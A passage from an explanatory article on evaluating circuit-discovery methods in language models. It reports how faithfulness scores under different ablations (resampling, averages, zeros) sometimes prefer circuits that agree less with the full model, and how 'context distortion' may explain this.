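On the same task, checking whether the altered signal looked normal by measuring its distance from the nearest real signals was worse than guessing at identifying the false successes. A similar distance is a reasonable way to find unusual profiles among records in a table, but inside a network, a small departure in the wrong direction can matter more than a large one that doesn't affect later layers.

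Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful experiments depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the direction that carried the genuine signal. The true rates could be higher, because their detector often misses pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

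### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Programs that search for circuits usually return many candidates, and researchers use a faithfulness score to choose between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the score picks the right one. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage, and measured two things:

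*F = minus the average KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, on 100 validation prompts*

*Q = the share of answers on 100 other prompts where the circuit agrees with the full model, including its mistakes.*

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match, so higher is better for both F and Q. Choosing between two circuits by the score gives the wrong result when the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

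Four search programs produced the candidates, on four tasks in trained language models. The table shows how often F preferred the worse circuit.

| Program | F uses resampling | F uses averages | F uses zeros | Average loss in Q per wrong choice, with resampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
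| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

With resampling, wrong choices were common, but the loss from them was usually small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three donors, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs may be practically tied, and a new set of prompts could reverse their order.

Errors were larger when Geng and colleagues made their own candidates by swapping components in and out of published circuits. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one. Ranking by F put the worse circuit first in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros, which is no better than chance. With zeros, the wrongly chosen circuit scored an average of 25.5 points lower on Q than the better one. (For this task alone, Q counts any year that is late enough,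 whether or not the full model gave the same answer.) But when the pairs included the published circuit for "John" and "Mary", the error rate was lower with zeros (3.9%) than with averages (33.9%).

Q is also limited, because Geng and colleagues always measured it with resampling. The "better" circuit is the one that works better with signals from other prompts, which might not be the one closer to what the intact model does. F also used resampling in the 4.4% case but used zeros in the 53.4% case, so part of the rise must reflect disagreement between the two ablations. Someone who trusted zeros could say that the error was in Q. The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% avoid this problem, since F and Q both used resampling.

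A high Q also doesn't prove that a circuit is the real mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. A circuit can even score a high Q while failing to reproduce the model's mistakes, if the model makes few of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the circuit for "John" and "Mary" at first reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding 63 more components at particular positions raised this to 75.1%. Those errors would matter most to someone who wants to predict the model's failures.

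Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to "context distortion", in which a circuit's components are intact but receive altered signals. To test this, they selected 100 wrong choices that appeared on both sets of prompts and lost at least half a point. For each pair of circuits, they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections. In 96 cases, at least one selection meant that F ranked the circuit with the higher Q first on both sets of prompts. This worked for 49 of the 50 errors that had occurred with resampling, so signals from real prompts can also distort the context.

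With fifty attempts, a repair could succeed by chance, although requiring it to work on both sets of prompts makes this less likely. It would help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct choice. If it did so nearly as often, the 96 reversals would be stronger evidence that the ranking is fragile than that it was wrong.

In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically a single group with 17 connections. The restored signals may only keep the circuit's surroundings normal, or they may do part of the task, in which case they belong in the circuit and the explanation that left them out was incomplete.
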